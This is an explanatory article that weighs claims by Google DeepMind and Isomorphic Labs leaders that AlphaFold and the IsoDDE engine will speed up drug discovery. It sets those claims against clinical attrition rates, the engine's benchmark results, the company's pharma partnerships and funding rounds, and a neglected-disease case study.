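# What DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs leaders claim about AlphaFold and faster drug discovery

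## What are AlphaFold and Isomorphic Labs, and where do they enter the making of a drug?

AlphaFold is a series of AI systems from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind that predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Isomorphic Labs is a London drug-design company that Alphabet, Google's parent, launched in November 2021 to build on AlphaFold. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, leads the company. He and John Jumper led the AlphaFold work together and shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

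Hassabis, Jumper and Isomorphic's executives have said that these systems will speed up the making of drugs and, in time, help to "solve all disease". Such statements tend to combine three claims. The first is that chemists will design good molecules sooner. The second is that medicines will reach patients sooner, which also depends on years of testing after the design is finished. The third is that the systems will help end disease, which would take a great many medicines and the knowledge of what to target with them. It's possible to believe the first claim and doubt the other two because of how companies make drugs.

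### From a disease to an approved medicine

A drug usually works by binding to a molecule in the body, most often a protein, and changing what that molecule does. Chemists call the molecule in the body the target and whatever binds to it a ligand. Drug discovery starts with choosing the target. According to *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*, a review of machine-learning methods, researchers usually look for genetic or biochemical evidence linking a protein to the disease. They then try to validate the target by confirming that the protein takes part in the disease and that acting on it will have a therapeutic effect. They must predict this effect long before any patient takes the drug, so a wrong choice of target can go unnoticed until clinical trials, where it counts as a failure of the drug.

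The next job is to find a hit, a molecule that binds to the target at all. Laboratories look for one by testing large libraries of compounds. Most reported hit rates are well below 1%, according to *An efficient computational chemistry approach to generating negative data*, which cites a screen against an opioid receptor in which 51 of 284,220 compounds were active. Screens that find nothing probably go unreported, so the true rates are likely even lower. The libraries also contain only a tiny fraction of possible drug-like molecules. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* puts the number of such molecules with up to 30 atoms at between 10²⁰ and 10²⁴. Testing 10²⁰ molecules at a million a second would take about three million years.

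Chemists modify a hit piece by piece so that it binds more tightly to the target (higher binding affinity) and less to other proteins (selectivity). It also has to dissolve, reach the right tissue, last long enough in the body and do no serious harm. In each round, chemists design a variant, make it, test it and use the result to design the next one. Preclinical work follows, with tests of toxicity and efficacy in several animal species. In the United States, the company must file an investigational new drug application (IND) before it first gives the compound to a person.

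*Brief Overview of Approaches and Challenges in New Antibiotic Development* gives a rule of thumb for the losses up to this point, in which a handful of 10,000 starting compounds enter trials and one or two win approval. It also gives a drug entering trials about a 10% chance of approval. These numbers don't fit together very well, since five candidates at 10% each would yield half an approval on average, so it is safest to rely only on their order of magnitude.

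The figures for trials in people are much better. Phase 1 tests safety and dose, Phase 2 looks for signs of effect, and Phase 3 tests for benefit in large groups. A regulator then reviews the results. Chancellor (2024), in *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?*, calculated pass rates for 2014 to 2023 from 10,954 programmes in a database owned by Citeline, which sells data on the drug industry. A programme is one drug for one disease, so a drug on trial for two diseases counts twice. The right-hand column below applies those rates in turn to 1,000 programmes.

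| Stage | Share that passes | Left of 1,000 that entered Phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 47.3% | 473 |
| Phase 2 | 28.0% | 132 |
| Phase 3 | 55.0% | 73 |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 67 |

The overall success rate of 6.7% is down from 10.4% in a widely cited 2014 analysis. Phase 2 has the lowest success rate by a wide margin. If a company designed its molecules so well that none failed in Phase 1, and the other rates stayed the same, about 14% would reach the market.

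Phase 1 pass rates were above 75% in 2006–08 and have since fallen below 40%. Chancellor attributes the fall to companies increasingly enrolling patients in Phase 1 and looking for early signs of effect, so they drop weak drugs sooner. A company that uses Phase 1 only to check safety will have a higher pass rate, but its drugs may be no better.

The odds of approval also depend on the disease. Nolan (2025) reported in *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI* that Isomorphic designs its own drug candidates in areas such as oncology and immunology. In the Citeline data, 4.7% of cancer programmes that enter Phase 1 end in approval, one of the lowest rates of any field, compared with 9.3% for autoimmune disease and immunology.

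The antibiotics overview gives a minimum of 10 to 12 years from preclinical work to the market. *Need for NAMs*, a review of drug failures by Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), gives an average of more than 13 years for developing one drug and attributes roughly three quarters of research and development costs to failures. Both durations are totals, so the time a faster design tool could save depends on how many of those years go into design. Even a tool that cut design time to nothing would not shorten the trials unless it also changed how companies run them.

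A better molecule could also help by failing less often, though how much depends on why drugs fail. Filipova and colleagues pooled peer-reviewed studies covering the years since 1963 and attributed 77% of reported clinical failures to biology, meaning that the drug was unsafe, didn't work, or was handled poorly by the body. The rest failed for commercial or strategic reasons, or for reasons that companies never disclosed.

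Several of the authors belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, and they use the number to argue that animal tests predict human results poorly. A critic named Groenen disputed that reading in a letter. The authors replied in *Six decades of evidence* that the evidence cited in the letter does not establish that decisions during clinical development cause most efficacy failures, or that attrition is mainly a matter of economics. The dispute is mostly about whether animal tests are to blame. For AlphaFold, it matters more that "biology" here covers a great deal, and the shape of a protein explains only a little of it.

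### What AlphaFold takes in and puts out

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which determines much of what the protein can do and what can bind to it. AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure, including the positions of its atoms, from its amino acid sequence. In 2020 it was recognized as a solution to a 50-year-old problem. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million structures, according to *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (Singh, 2026).

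Chemists can search such a structure of a drug's target protein for a pocket where a small molecule might fit, even if no laboratory has determined the protein's shape by experiment. But AlphaFold 2 shows the protein without a drug in the pocket.

AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released in May 2024, fills in some of that. It takes a set of molecules, which can include proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drug candidates, and predicts how they fit together. (*About Isomorphic Labs*, a company profile on Bionity, says it covers "all of life's molecules" with "unprecedented accuracy", which is the company's description of its own product.) A chemist who has found a hit can use the predicted fit to see which parts of the molecule touch the protein, and so which might be worth changing.

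Both systems are therefore used in the early steps of making a drug. AlphaFold 2 helps researchers study a target and search for hits, while AlphaFold 3 helps them search for hits and improve the ones they find. Choosing the right protein to target depends mostly on other evidence, and clinical trials come long after either system is used.

Even in the early steps, a predicted structure leaves much unknown, most immediately binding affinity, which is how firmly a ligand holds on to its target. *Machine Learning for RNA-Targeting Drug Design* treats position and affinity as separate tasks: one method generates the pose, meaning the position of the ligand on its target, and others score the pose or predict the affinity. The paper is about drugs that target RNA, but the distinction also applies to proteins. Two similar molecules can occupy the same pocket in almost the same position while one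 binds far more tightly, and a chemist may not be able to tell which from the structures alone. Isomorphic has since built IsoDDE, an unreleased drug design engine consisting of a set of models, to go beyond what AlphaFold 3 does.

A structure of a drug bound to its intended target is even less informative about toxicity. The molecule can fit that target well and still damage the liver, because the harm may come from another protein it binds to or from whatever the body turns it into, and the structure includes neither.

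A structure of the target, however accurate, can't show whether acting on that target will help patients. If the protein matters little to the disease, a drug that binds it perfectly will do nothing useful, and the company may not find out until Phase 2. There is a clear mechanism by which AlphaFold could speed up design, whatever the size of the effect. But the claim that it raises the odds of success in Phase 2 also requires either better choice of targets or evidence that poorly designed molecules cause many of the failures there.

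### How Isomorphic Labs began

Hassabis announced the company in a post dated 1 November (Isomorphic Labs, 2021). Kahn (2021) reported the news three days later in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery*. Hassabis described a commercial venture that would "reimagine the entire drug discovery process from first principles", with AI at its centre, and partner with pharmaceutical companies. He called AlphaFold 2 an "important first proof point" and said much more was to come.

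Isomorphic Labs takes its name from Hassabis's idea that biology can be thought of as an information processing system, and so may share an underlying structure with information science. Mathematicians call such a correspondence an isomorphism. He argued that biology is probably too messy for neat equations, but that AI might describe it the way mathematics describes physics. The success of AlphaFold 2 is some evidence for this, though it comes from only one problem, with a single kind of input, a single kind of output, and an answer that experiments can check. Predicting whether a drug will help a sick person is a much messier problem.

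In the post, Hassabis expected AI to "massively accelerate the drug discovery process". *Net present value approaches for drug discovery* follows the industry's usage, in which discovery starts once there is a target and ends when Phase 1 begins. Taken literally, then, Hassabis was promising speed only in the years before clinical trials. The post ends with a broader hope, to "find cures for some of humanity's most devastating diseases", but gives no date for the cures or for a first drug.

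Isomorphic Labs was closely tied to Alphabet from the start. When it named its first managers, the company described itself as an Alphabet subsidiary and a new Alphabet "bet", with Hassabis as its founder and acting chief executive. Google funded the company in November 2021, according to NBC Philadelphia. Hassabis also remained DeepMind's chief executive, partly to make it easier for the two companies to work together, according to the founding post. Outside investors first put money into Isomorphic Labs in 2025.

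### Who the speakers are

All of this gives the people who make the claims a stake in them. They also know the unreleased systems better than anyone outside, so their stake is no reason to dismiss what they say. Their job titles have changed several times, so the meaning of a quotation depends slightly on when the speaker said it.

Hassabis became chief executive of Isomorphic for its "initial phase" and was still leading the company nearly five years later. His role at DeepMind changed on 5 August 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that he was giving up the chief executive title to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and had told staff to expect him to spend more time at Isomorphic. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over DeepMind's daily operations. Axios' *Google DeepMind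 CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) confirmed the move and added that Hassabis would continue to lead Isomorphic. Google's *Featured authors* page also lists his two new titles.

Jumper was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google DeepMind. On 19 June 2026, after nearly nine years there, Jumper announced a move to Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. DeepMind confirmed the departure to Reuters, Singh reported, and Anthropic did not immediately answer a question about the new role. Before that summer, Jumper spoke about AlphaFold as a DeepMind employee.

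Colin Murdoch, a member of Isomorphic's founding team, was both president of Isomorphic and chief business officer of Google DeepMind when he talked to Nolan in July 2025 about coming human trials. That November, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced that Murdoch would step down as president and that Max Jaderberg would take over on 1 January 2026. Jaderberg, another founding member, had been the company's chief AI officer and had led the development of its drug design engine.

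## How do the leaders say AlphaFold shortens drug design, and what supports them?

The clearest time saving so far is in finding the shape of a protein, the task AlphaFold 2 was built for. This often took years and millions of dollars. With AlphaFold 2, researchers could mostly get an answer in a few hours for a few dollars, according to an essay by the blogger couteiral. When Isomorphic's leaders talk about speed, they usually mean designing a whole drug, and there is less evidence of time saved there.

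### What they have said would get faster

In 2021, Hassabis promised faster drug discovery but did not say how much faster. When AlphaFold 3 came out in May 2024, he called its predictions of how molecules interact "incredibly important for drug discovery", Fortune (2024) reported. Jumper told the magazine that the model was "an evolution of AlphaFold 2", though a really big one. His remark is more guarded because it only compares the two models, without a promise about drugs.

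Jaderberg has been more explicit about what AlphaFold leaves undone. In a 2025 interview, Sequoia Capital's *The Quest to ‘Solve All Diseases’ with AI*, he said that drug design would need about half a dozen AlphaFolds. He wanted a general engine that chemists could apply repeatedly to any target in any disease. In NVIDIA's *Isomorphic Labs Rethinks Drug Discovery With AI*, he contrasted this with the "target-specific, siloed approach" of conventional drug development. In a November 2025 interview published by Isomorphic Labs (2025), he said the engine was "improving every week".

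The claims got stronger in 2026. In May, Jaderberg said in an Isomorphic Labs announcement that the engine was "identifying viable candidates with unprecedented speed". In November, in another announcement from Isomorphic Labs (2026), Hassabis said it was "generating molecules with unprecedented precision and speed". Both men were announcing new funding, and neither gave a baseline for comparison. Jaderberg's claim is the bigger one, because a candidate is a compound that a company has chosen to take towards trials, and chemists may discard many molecules before they have one.

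The best source for a figure is the written evidence Isomorphic Labs gave to a UK parliamentary inquiry in 2026. The company said the industry takes an average of six years to find a disease target and a potential drug candidate, and wrote that AI "is capable of compressing that to months". This claim covers more than AlphaFold does, because it includes choosing the target. It also describes what AI could do, and the company cited no programme of its own that had gone from target to candidate in months.

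Jaderberg has also spoken about the difficulties of real laboratory work. "It's humbling when rubber meets the road", he said, as Fortune (2026) reported in January.

### Where the time would come from

Isomorphic wants to do much of the testing in each round of drug design on a computer, so that the laboratory makes fewer molecules and each one is a better bet. The process goes roughly like this:

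1. A model predicts the shape of the target from its amino acid sequence.
2. The chemists, or another model, look for a pocket where a drug could bind.
3. A generative model proposes molecules that might suit the pocket.
4. Predictive models estimate how each molecule would sit in the pocket and how tightly it would hold on.
5. Chemists make the most promising molecules, test them and start again with what they have learned.

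AlphaFold 2 predicts a target's shape, and AlphaFold 3 adds how a molecule sits in the target's pocket. IsoDDE also looks for pockets and estimates binding affinity. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026), the affinity estimate helps chemists better choose which compounds merit costly laboratory testing.

A hypothetical example shows why the filter matters. If 1% of the proposed molecules were good and the laboratory could make 50, chemists picking at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one good molecule. If the filter made good molecules ten times as common among the 50, they would find five on average. They would learn more from each round and probably need fewer rounds.

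A bad filter would waste time. The risk is greatest with unfamiliar proteins and chemistry, where a new drug would also be most valuable. Independent researchers have found that models that predict a protein and its ligand together tend to do better when the correct structure resembles one in their training data. In one test, researchers altered binding sites until the ligand could no longer physically fit. The models still placed it there with high confidence, which suggests that they were partly reproducing similar structures from training.

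### What Isomorphic measured

Isomorphic Labs says that IsoDDE is much better at predicting unfamiliar molecular interactions. The evidence is the company's 27-page technical report of 10 February 2026, *Accurate Predictions of Novel Biomolecular Interactions with IsoDDE*. Its main test used Runs N' Poses, a public benchmark that sorts protein-ligand pairs by how closely they resemble the training data. The table gives results from the report as listed in Clinical Laboratory International's *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*.

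| Task | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of ligand and protein, least familiar cases (Runs N' Poses) | 50% correct | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
| Fit of ligand and protein, general test (FoldBench) | 75.99% correct | AlphaFold 3: 64.90% |
| Fit of antibody and its target, 334 new cases, high accuracy | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17% |
| Binding affinity (FEP+ 4), correlation with experiment | 0.85 | Physics simulation: 0.78 |
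| Binding affinity (OpenFE), correlation with experiment | 0.73 | Physics simulation: 0.72 |
| Binding affinity (CASP16), score | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |
| Finding pockets, score out of 1 | 0.75 | P2Rank, an open-source tool: 0.51 |
| Finding hidden pockets, score out of 1 | 0.17 | P2Rank: 0.10 |

IsoDDE is right about twice as often as AlphaFold 3 on the cases least like the training data, though it still gets half of them wrong. The gap is much smaller on FoldBench, at 11 percentage points. According to AIgazine, IsoDDE succeeds about 95% of the time on the cases most like the training data, and its rivals succeed somewhat less often.

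AlphaFold 3's measured accuracy depends heavily on the test. In 2024 its developers reported that it accurately predicted 76% of protein interactions with small molecules, against 52% for the alternative they tested, according to Fortune (2024). On the hardest part of Runs N' Poses, it scores 23.3%. The tests differ in more than difficulty, but a chemist working on a truly new target should probably expect accuracy closer to 23.3%.

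The affinity results may matter more for speed. The standard method is free energy perturbation, a physics simulation that estimates how changing a molecule affects its binding strength. It takes a lot of computing and needs an experimental structure of the protein. IsoDDE needs no such structure, and its estimates track laboratory measurements at least as well, clearly better on one benchmark and barely better on the other. Even equal accuracy would be useful if IsoDDE is much faster and works on proteins that nobody has crystallised.

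Some pockets are hidden and open only when a ligand binds. The company's favourite example is on cereblon, a protein that helps cells tag damaged proteins for disposal. For 15 years researchers believed there was one main way to drug cereblon, through the pocket where thalidomide binds. Experimenters then found a hidden pocket elsewhere on it. Isomorphic Labs (2026) reported that its engine, IsoDDE, located both pockets from the protein's sequence alone, and that pocket predictions take seconds.

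The result is impressive, but Isomorphic chose which example to show and ran the test after the experimenters had found the pocket. The 15 years are how long the old belief lasted, so they are a poor measure of how long a search takes. IsoDDE's average score on hidden pockets is 0.17, where 1 would be perfect. Random guessing would also score very low, because few parts of a protein belong to such a pocket, and 0.17 is better than the open-source tool's score. Still, some searches probably won't go as well as the one on cereblon.

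These benchmarks make it more believable that chemists could skip some experiments, but none of them measures how much time that would save.

### What outside scientists made of it

IsoDDE impressed many specialists. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, who works on open-source versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4" in Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*. AlQuraishi singled out the results on molecules very different from the training data, and said they suggested the company had done "something pretty novel". James Fraser of the University of California, San Francisco, told Endpoints News that such results had "seemed far beyond other groups".

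They also complained that Isomorphic had explained almost nothing, and the company has no plans to say more. Jaderberg told *Nature*, in an article that Scientific American reprinted, that the models were "profoundly different" from other efforts. He credited the advance to a combination of computing power, data and algorithms, an explanation that would apply to nearly every advance in AI. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 openly and put more restrictions on the use of AlphaFold 3. Only Isomorphic and its partners can run IsoDDE.

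Isomorphic's secrecy makes its numbers harder to trust. A model's test score comes out too high if its training data includes close relatives of the test cases. Pat Walters, a veteran of computational drug discovery, told Endpoints News that this happens very easily with models that predict a molecule's activity. Walters said Isomorphic had not described how it separated the training and test sets, so "it's tough to gauge performance". This is a bigger worry for the affinity results than for the Runs N' Poses result, because Runs N' Poses sorts its cases by similarity to known structures. Even for that benchmark, outsiders can't check what was in Isomorphic's training data.

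Ramy Farid, chief executive of Schrödinger, said that the comparison with physics simulations lacked detail and "could easily lead to incorrect conclusions". Farid has a commercial interest, because Schrödinger sells physics-based software. But his complaint is reasonable, and Isomorphic could answer it by publishing its methods.

Nobody outside Isomorphic knows whether the gains come from better algorithms or from private data. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, pointed out that Isomorphic had long sought access to drug companies' unpublished structures. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed the open-source model Boltz-2 and now runs a rival organisation, doubted that private data was essential, because his own team was seeing large gains without it. If Corso is right, others may catch up fairly soon, which would let outsiders test a system of similar quality.

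In the newsletter post *Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not*, amorehead called laboratory validation the "ultimate litmus test" and noted that Isomorphic had not yet discussed any for the new engine.

### Target D

Isomorphic has since described some laboratory work. Jaderberg's article marking the company's fifth anniversary included a project on an unnamed protein, "Target D". The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 covered it enthusiastically on 3 October in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷* (2026).

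By that account, a designer specifies which protein the drug must act on and how, how selective it must be, how well it must dissolve and how easily it must enter cells. AI agents then search for molecules that meet these requirements. They first try many kinds of chemical skeleton, then concentrate on the most promising regions. Because improving one property often makes another worse, they look for molecules in which no property can be improved without worsening another. The search took two to four days.

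The researchers compared the AI-designed molecules with reference compounds that human experts had taken three to five years to develop. They measured how strongly the molecules acted at different concentrations, and the AI designs reportedly did very well. 新智元 called them a perfect starting point for further development.

If the account is right, this is the most direct evidence that AlphaFold speeds up drug design, since it concerns real molecules and gives a specific time. But the comparison isn't fair, because the two to four days cover only the computer search, while the experts' three to five years presumably included making and testing compounds. The experts also published their work, so the engine may have been trained on it. And a starting point for development still needs more work before it becomes a drug candidate.

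新智元 also wrote that the AI had conquered a chemical universe of 10⁶⁰ possible molecules in days. (This is far more than the 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ quoted earlier for molecules of up to 30 atoms because such estimates depend heavily on which molecules are counted.) No computer could check them all. At a billion molecules a second, it would check about 3.5 × 10¹⁴ in four days. The agents must be sampling a tiny fraction of the molecules and using their predictions to decide where to look next, so the quality of the result depends on how accurate those predictions are.

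The coverage also claims more about toxicity than the company does. 新智元 listed it among the problems the engine can solve. Isomorphic wrote in its evidence to Parliament that new laboratory methods could produce training data that might "one day" allow toxicity predictions in the earliest phases of discovery.

### Was structure ever the bottleneck?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that medicines will arrive much sooner. Chemists were designing drugs long before AlphaFold, often without a good structure of the target, and many drugs that bind their targets well still fail in Phase 2. If the slow and risky part is finding out what helps patients, then a lack of good structures wasn't what delayed new medicines. couteiral adds that one might have expected AlphaFold 2 to lead to a series of further breakthroughs in AI for proteins, but thinks it didn't.

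Isomorphic conceded part of this in its February post, writing that understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for running drug programmes on a computer. The company says IsoDDE now also predicts affinity and finds pockets, and Jaderberg makes the same point when he talks about half a dozen AlphaFolds. This answers the complaint about structure well. It does less to answer the complaint about patients, because affinity and pockets, like structure, concern how a molecule binds.

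The blogger Dubach suggests a possible way round this. IsoDDE can model proteins that change shape around a drug, and understanding these changes better may improve predictions of whether the drug works. Dubach calls this "plausible but unproven". It might help with drugs that fail because they bind badly or hit the wrong proteins, but not with those aimed at the wrong target.

Isomorphic evidently doesn't think that protein structure is enough for choosing targets either. In its evidence to Parliament, the company cited research finding that drugs with support from human genetics are over 2.5 times as likely to succeed in trials, and asked the government for better access to genetic and cell data linked to patients' outcomes.

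Google DeepMind, Hassabis's other company, has run into a similar problem in basic research. Its essay on AI agents in science describes a microbiologist whose team had spent most of a decade finding out how certain superbugs pass on antibiotic resistance. DeepMind's Co-Scientist system returned five ranked explanations within two days. DeepMind calls checking such ideas the new bottleneck, and in medicine much of that checking involves tests in people.

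### How much of the calendar is left

Suppose, for illustration, that a drug takes 12 years from start to approval, and that designing the molecule takes three of them. If AI cuts the design time to three months, the whole process takes 9.25 years, which is 23% less. Patients would notice the difference, but it is much smaller than a cut from "years to months". Even if design took only three days, the process would still take about nine years.

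The company's six-year figure gives a larger saving because it includes finding the target. If that work took six of the same 12 years and shrank to six months, the total would fall by 46%, to 6.5 years. Much of the saving therefore depends on whether AI can speed up the choice of target without making it worse. A hasty choice could lose more time in failed trials than it saved at the start.

Faster design could also help by letting a company test more drugs. At the 6.7% success rate given earlier for drugs entering trials, a team that produced four candidates in the time one used to take would have about a 24% chance of at least one approval, if their outcomes were independent. But four drugs aimed at the same wrong target would probably all fail. The company would also have to pay for four sets of trials.

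## What have the partnerships and the money raised delivered?

By late November 2026, Isomorphic had signed research deals with four large drug companies and raised about $7.7 billion from investors, but it had not put a drug into human trials. The deals are still some evidence of progress, because the partners can see results that Isomorphic doesn't publish, and one of them has since agreed to more work.

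### The first two deals

Isomorphic announced its first two partnerships, both for small-molecule drugs, on 7 January 2024, four months before AlphaFold 3 came out. The American company Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront and up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments for work on several targets, according to Isomorphic Labs' Lilly announcement (2024). The Swiss company Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront, some research costs and up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments for work on three targets, according to Isomorphic Labs' Novartis announcement (2024). Both companies would also owe royalties if a drug reached the market.

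Isomorphic would bring its models, including the new AlphaFold, and a lot of computing power. Fiona Marshall, president of biomedical research at Novartis, said the work combined AI and data science with medicinal chemistry and knowledge of diseases.

In a joint notice about its deals with Lilly and Novartis, Isomorphic Labs (2024) put their potential value at "nearly $3 billion", not counting royalties. The two upfront payments total $82.5 million and the milestones are worth at most $2.9 billion, so only about 2.8% of the headline sum was certain. Novartis's share of research costs would raise this somewhat, but the amount isn't public. The rest depends on drugs that didn't exist yet. That condition can get lost in news coverage, such as pharmaphorum's *J&J bets on Isomorphic for AI-powered drug hunt*, which says Lilly and Novartis "pledged almost $3 billion".

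The milestone payments will probably total far less than $2.9 billion. If every programme reached human trials and all the milestone money fell due on approval, the average payout at the 6.7% success rate given earlier would be roughly $194 million. The real number could be higher, because such contracts usually include some payment for earlier steps, or lower, because many programmes never reach trials.

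The drug companies' upfront payments were small next to the possible gains, but a partner also spends its own scientists' time. Dubach's claim in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that the companies lose almost nothing if the drugs fail therefore goes a bit far.

The company called the deals a "testament" to its approach and progress. Hassabis spoke more about what Isomorphic would contribute than about what the deals proved, while Marshall said that technologies like AlphaFold "hold the potential to transform how we discover new drugs". At that point, the deals mainly showed that two well-informed buyers thought it was worth paying $82.5 million to test that potential.

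### What the later deals add

| Deal | Announced | Work covered | Upfront payment | Milestone ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | January 2024 | Small molecules, several targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion |
| Novartis | January 2024 | Small molecules, three targets | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion |
| Novartis expansion | February 2025 | Up to three more programmes | "Same financial terms" | "Same financial terms" |
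| Johnson & Johnson | January 2026 | Several targets and types of drug | Not public | Not public |
| MSD | November 2026 | Small molecules, one cancer target | Not public | Not public |

The Novartis expansion is the best evidence of what the partnerships have delivered. Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced it thirteen months after the original deal. Marshall said Novartis had deliberately picked "particularly challenging targets" for the first programmes and had since seen Isomorphic explore "new chemical spaces" that traditional methods couldn't reach. Hassabis called the expansion "further evidence of the enormous potential impact AI will have" on the speed of drug discovery.

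Novartis had seen the engine used for a year on real targets it had chosen, and its chemists knew how hard those targets were. It would have had little reason to ask for more if the designs had been poor. In that respect the renewal is better evidence than a benchmark, because the developer decides which benchmark results to publish.

But thirteen months is too short to learn whether a new drug helps patients, so Novartis can't have based the renewal on that. An unusual molecule can also fail in trials as easily as a familiar one. Neither company gave a figure for time saved, so Novartis may have renewed because the designs were novel rather than because they were quick. The renewal may also have been fairly cheap, since the announcement doesn't make clear whether "the same financial terms" included a second upfront payment. PharmaCompass, an industry database, lists $37.5 million beside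 the expansion, but it may have carried over the sum from the original deal.

Isomorphic Labs' own list of partnerships, *Ambitious challenges demand pioneering collaborations*, includes no expansion of the Lilly deal. This may mean little, since the deal covered an unstated number of targets from the start.

The Johnson & Johnson deal divides the work most clearly. Isomorphic makes the predictions and designs on computers, while Johnson & Johnson runs the laboratory tests and takes the programmes forward, according to Isomorphic Labs (2026). Johnson & Johnson will therefore learn how often the predictions are right. Outside scientists want to know this about IsoDDE, but neither company has promised to publish it. The deal also covers larger molecules such as antibodies.

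Sarah Skerratt, Isomorphic's chief research officer, said the partnership was "about more than speed" and would tackle targets that have been difficult to drug. This is different from claiming that the work will take months instead of years. The first drug for such a target would be valuable even if it took as long to design as usual.

The deal with Merck, the American company known abroad as MSD, came on 19 November 2026. Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026) reports that Merck will supply data for Isomorphic's engine and handle everything from preclinical work to sales. George Addona, a head of discovery at Merck's research laboratories, said the companies "aim to identify new ways to design and create better candidates faster".

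The MSD contract also lets Isomorphic pay part of the development costs in exchange for higher royalties. If Isomorphic does so, it will be risking its own money on a particular drug, which would be more informative than anything its executives have said about the partnership.

### The investors' money

Isomorphic has raised about 93 times as much from investors as Lilly and Novartis paid upfront.

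| Announced | Sum | Lead investors | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Develop the design engine, hire staff and take the company's own programmes into the clinic |
| 12 May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Scale up the engine, hire staff and move more programmes towards the clinic |
| 17 November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Improve the models, study disease biology and build the means to run clinical trials |

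Hassabis's language changed from one funding round to the next. In the first, he said the money would "turbocharge" the engine and the mission was "one day solving all disease with the help of AI" (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). By May 2026, he was saying that "we have shown our approach is fundamentally sound" and calling the round "a massive vote of confidence" (Isomorphic Labs, 2026). In November he spoke of "driving our first therapeutic programs towards clinical trials".

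"Fundamentally sound" is a fair description if it means that the engine makes useful predictions about molecules, which benchmark results and a renewed partnership supported. But nobody had shown that the approach produces medicines, because no patient had taken a drug developed with it.

The company described the May round as "further validation" of its progress, and its announcements include a lot of praise from investors. In 2025, Joshua Kushner of Thrive Capital said Isomorphic had "earned a rare position to define a new age of drug discovery". In 2026, Krishna Yeshwant of GV, Alphabet's venture arm, called its team "the premier group at the intersection of AI and drug discovery". When the $5 billion round closed, Neil Mehta of Greenoaks praised the systems' "remarkable accuracy", and Konstantine Buhler of Sequoia Capital spoke of "a growing portfolio of drug candidates". Their firms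 all own part of the company and benefit if others think highly of it. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, has the same interest but was more careful, referring to the "early promise of the technology platform".

The investors' decisions deserve more weight than their statements. They have probably seen private results, and Thrive invested twice more after its first investment. pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) presented the latest round as another sign of investors' "insatiable appetite" for AI companies. But Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, noted that the round came during a sell-off of technology stocks, and that Isomorphic's two rounds that year were the largest in biotech. General enthusiasm for AI is therefore a less satisfying explanation for the investment in Isomorphic.

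Even so, an investor can back Isomorphic without thinking it likely to succeed. The company declined to disclose its valuation, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, which cites Reuters, but pharmaphorum gives an estimate of $50 billion. Someone could sensibly invest at that price if they saw a one in ten chance of Isomorphic becoming worth $600 billion and expected it to be worth nothing otherwise.

So far, the money has mostly bought capacity to do more work. Isomorphic Labs says it will spend some of the newest funding on understanding disease mechanisms, including through new partnerships. That could help it choose targets.

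### The neglected-disease project

The most detailed public account of AlphaFold helping with a particular drug comes from DeepMind's work with the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a Geneva non-profit. DNDi wrote in its annual report that its discovery team was invited in 2021 to try AlphaFold on a problem that standard laboratory methods couldn't solve. The collaboration covered Chagas disease and leishmaniasis, two parasitic diseases that affect up to 23 million people, according to BBC News' *DeepMind uses AI to tackle neglected deadly diseases*.

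Analytics Drift reported that researchers studying Chagas disease had found a molecule that binds to a protein on the parasite and kills it, and that they hoped AlphaFold would help them study the protein. DeepMind's *The race to cure a billion people from a deadly parasitic disease* (2022) provides much more detail on leishmaniasis.

DNDi's chemists had a molecule that killed the parasite that causes leishmaniasis, but they couldn't improve it. Each change they made either destroyed its potency or had little effect, partly because they didn't know which protein the molecule acted on. "We were about to give up," said Benjamin Perry, a medicinal chemist at DNDi.

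They sent the molecule to Michael Barrett at the University of Glasgow, who gave it to the parasites and measured how their chemistry changed. The parasites made fewer phospholipids, the fats that make up cell membranes, and one ingredient of those fats built up. Barrett concluded that the molecule was blocking the enzyme that turns this ingredient into phospholipids. The enzyme is embedded in the membrane, and such proteins are so hard to work with that finding its structure by experiment would have been close to impossible.

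DeepMind's team ran the enzyme's amino acid sequence through AlphaFold and sent back a predicted structure. Barrett's group then modeled on a computer how the molecule fits into it, which gave the chemists an idea of where to add or remove atoms. AlphaFold also predicted the structure of the human version of the enzyme, which a safe drug would have to avoid affecting.

The researchers used AlphaFold fairly late in the project, when the chemists already had the molecule and Barrett had found the target by studying the parasite's metabolism. The prediction gave them a structure they could not otherwise get and may have rescued a stalled project, but it saved time on only one step.

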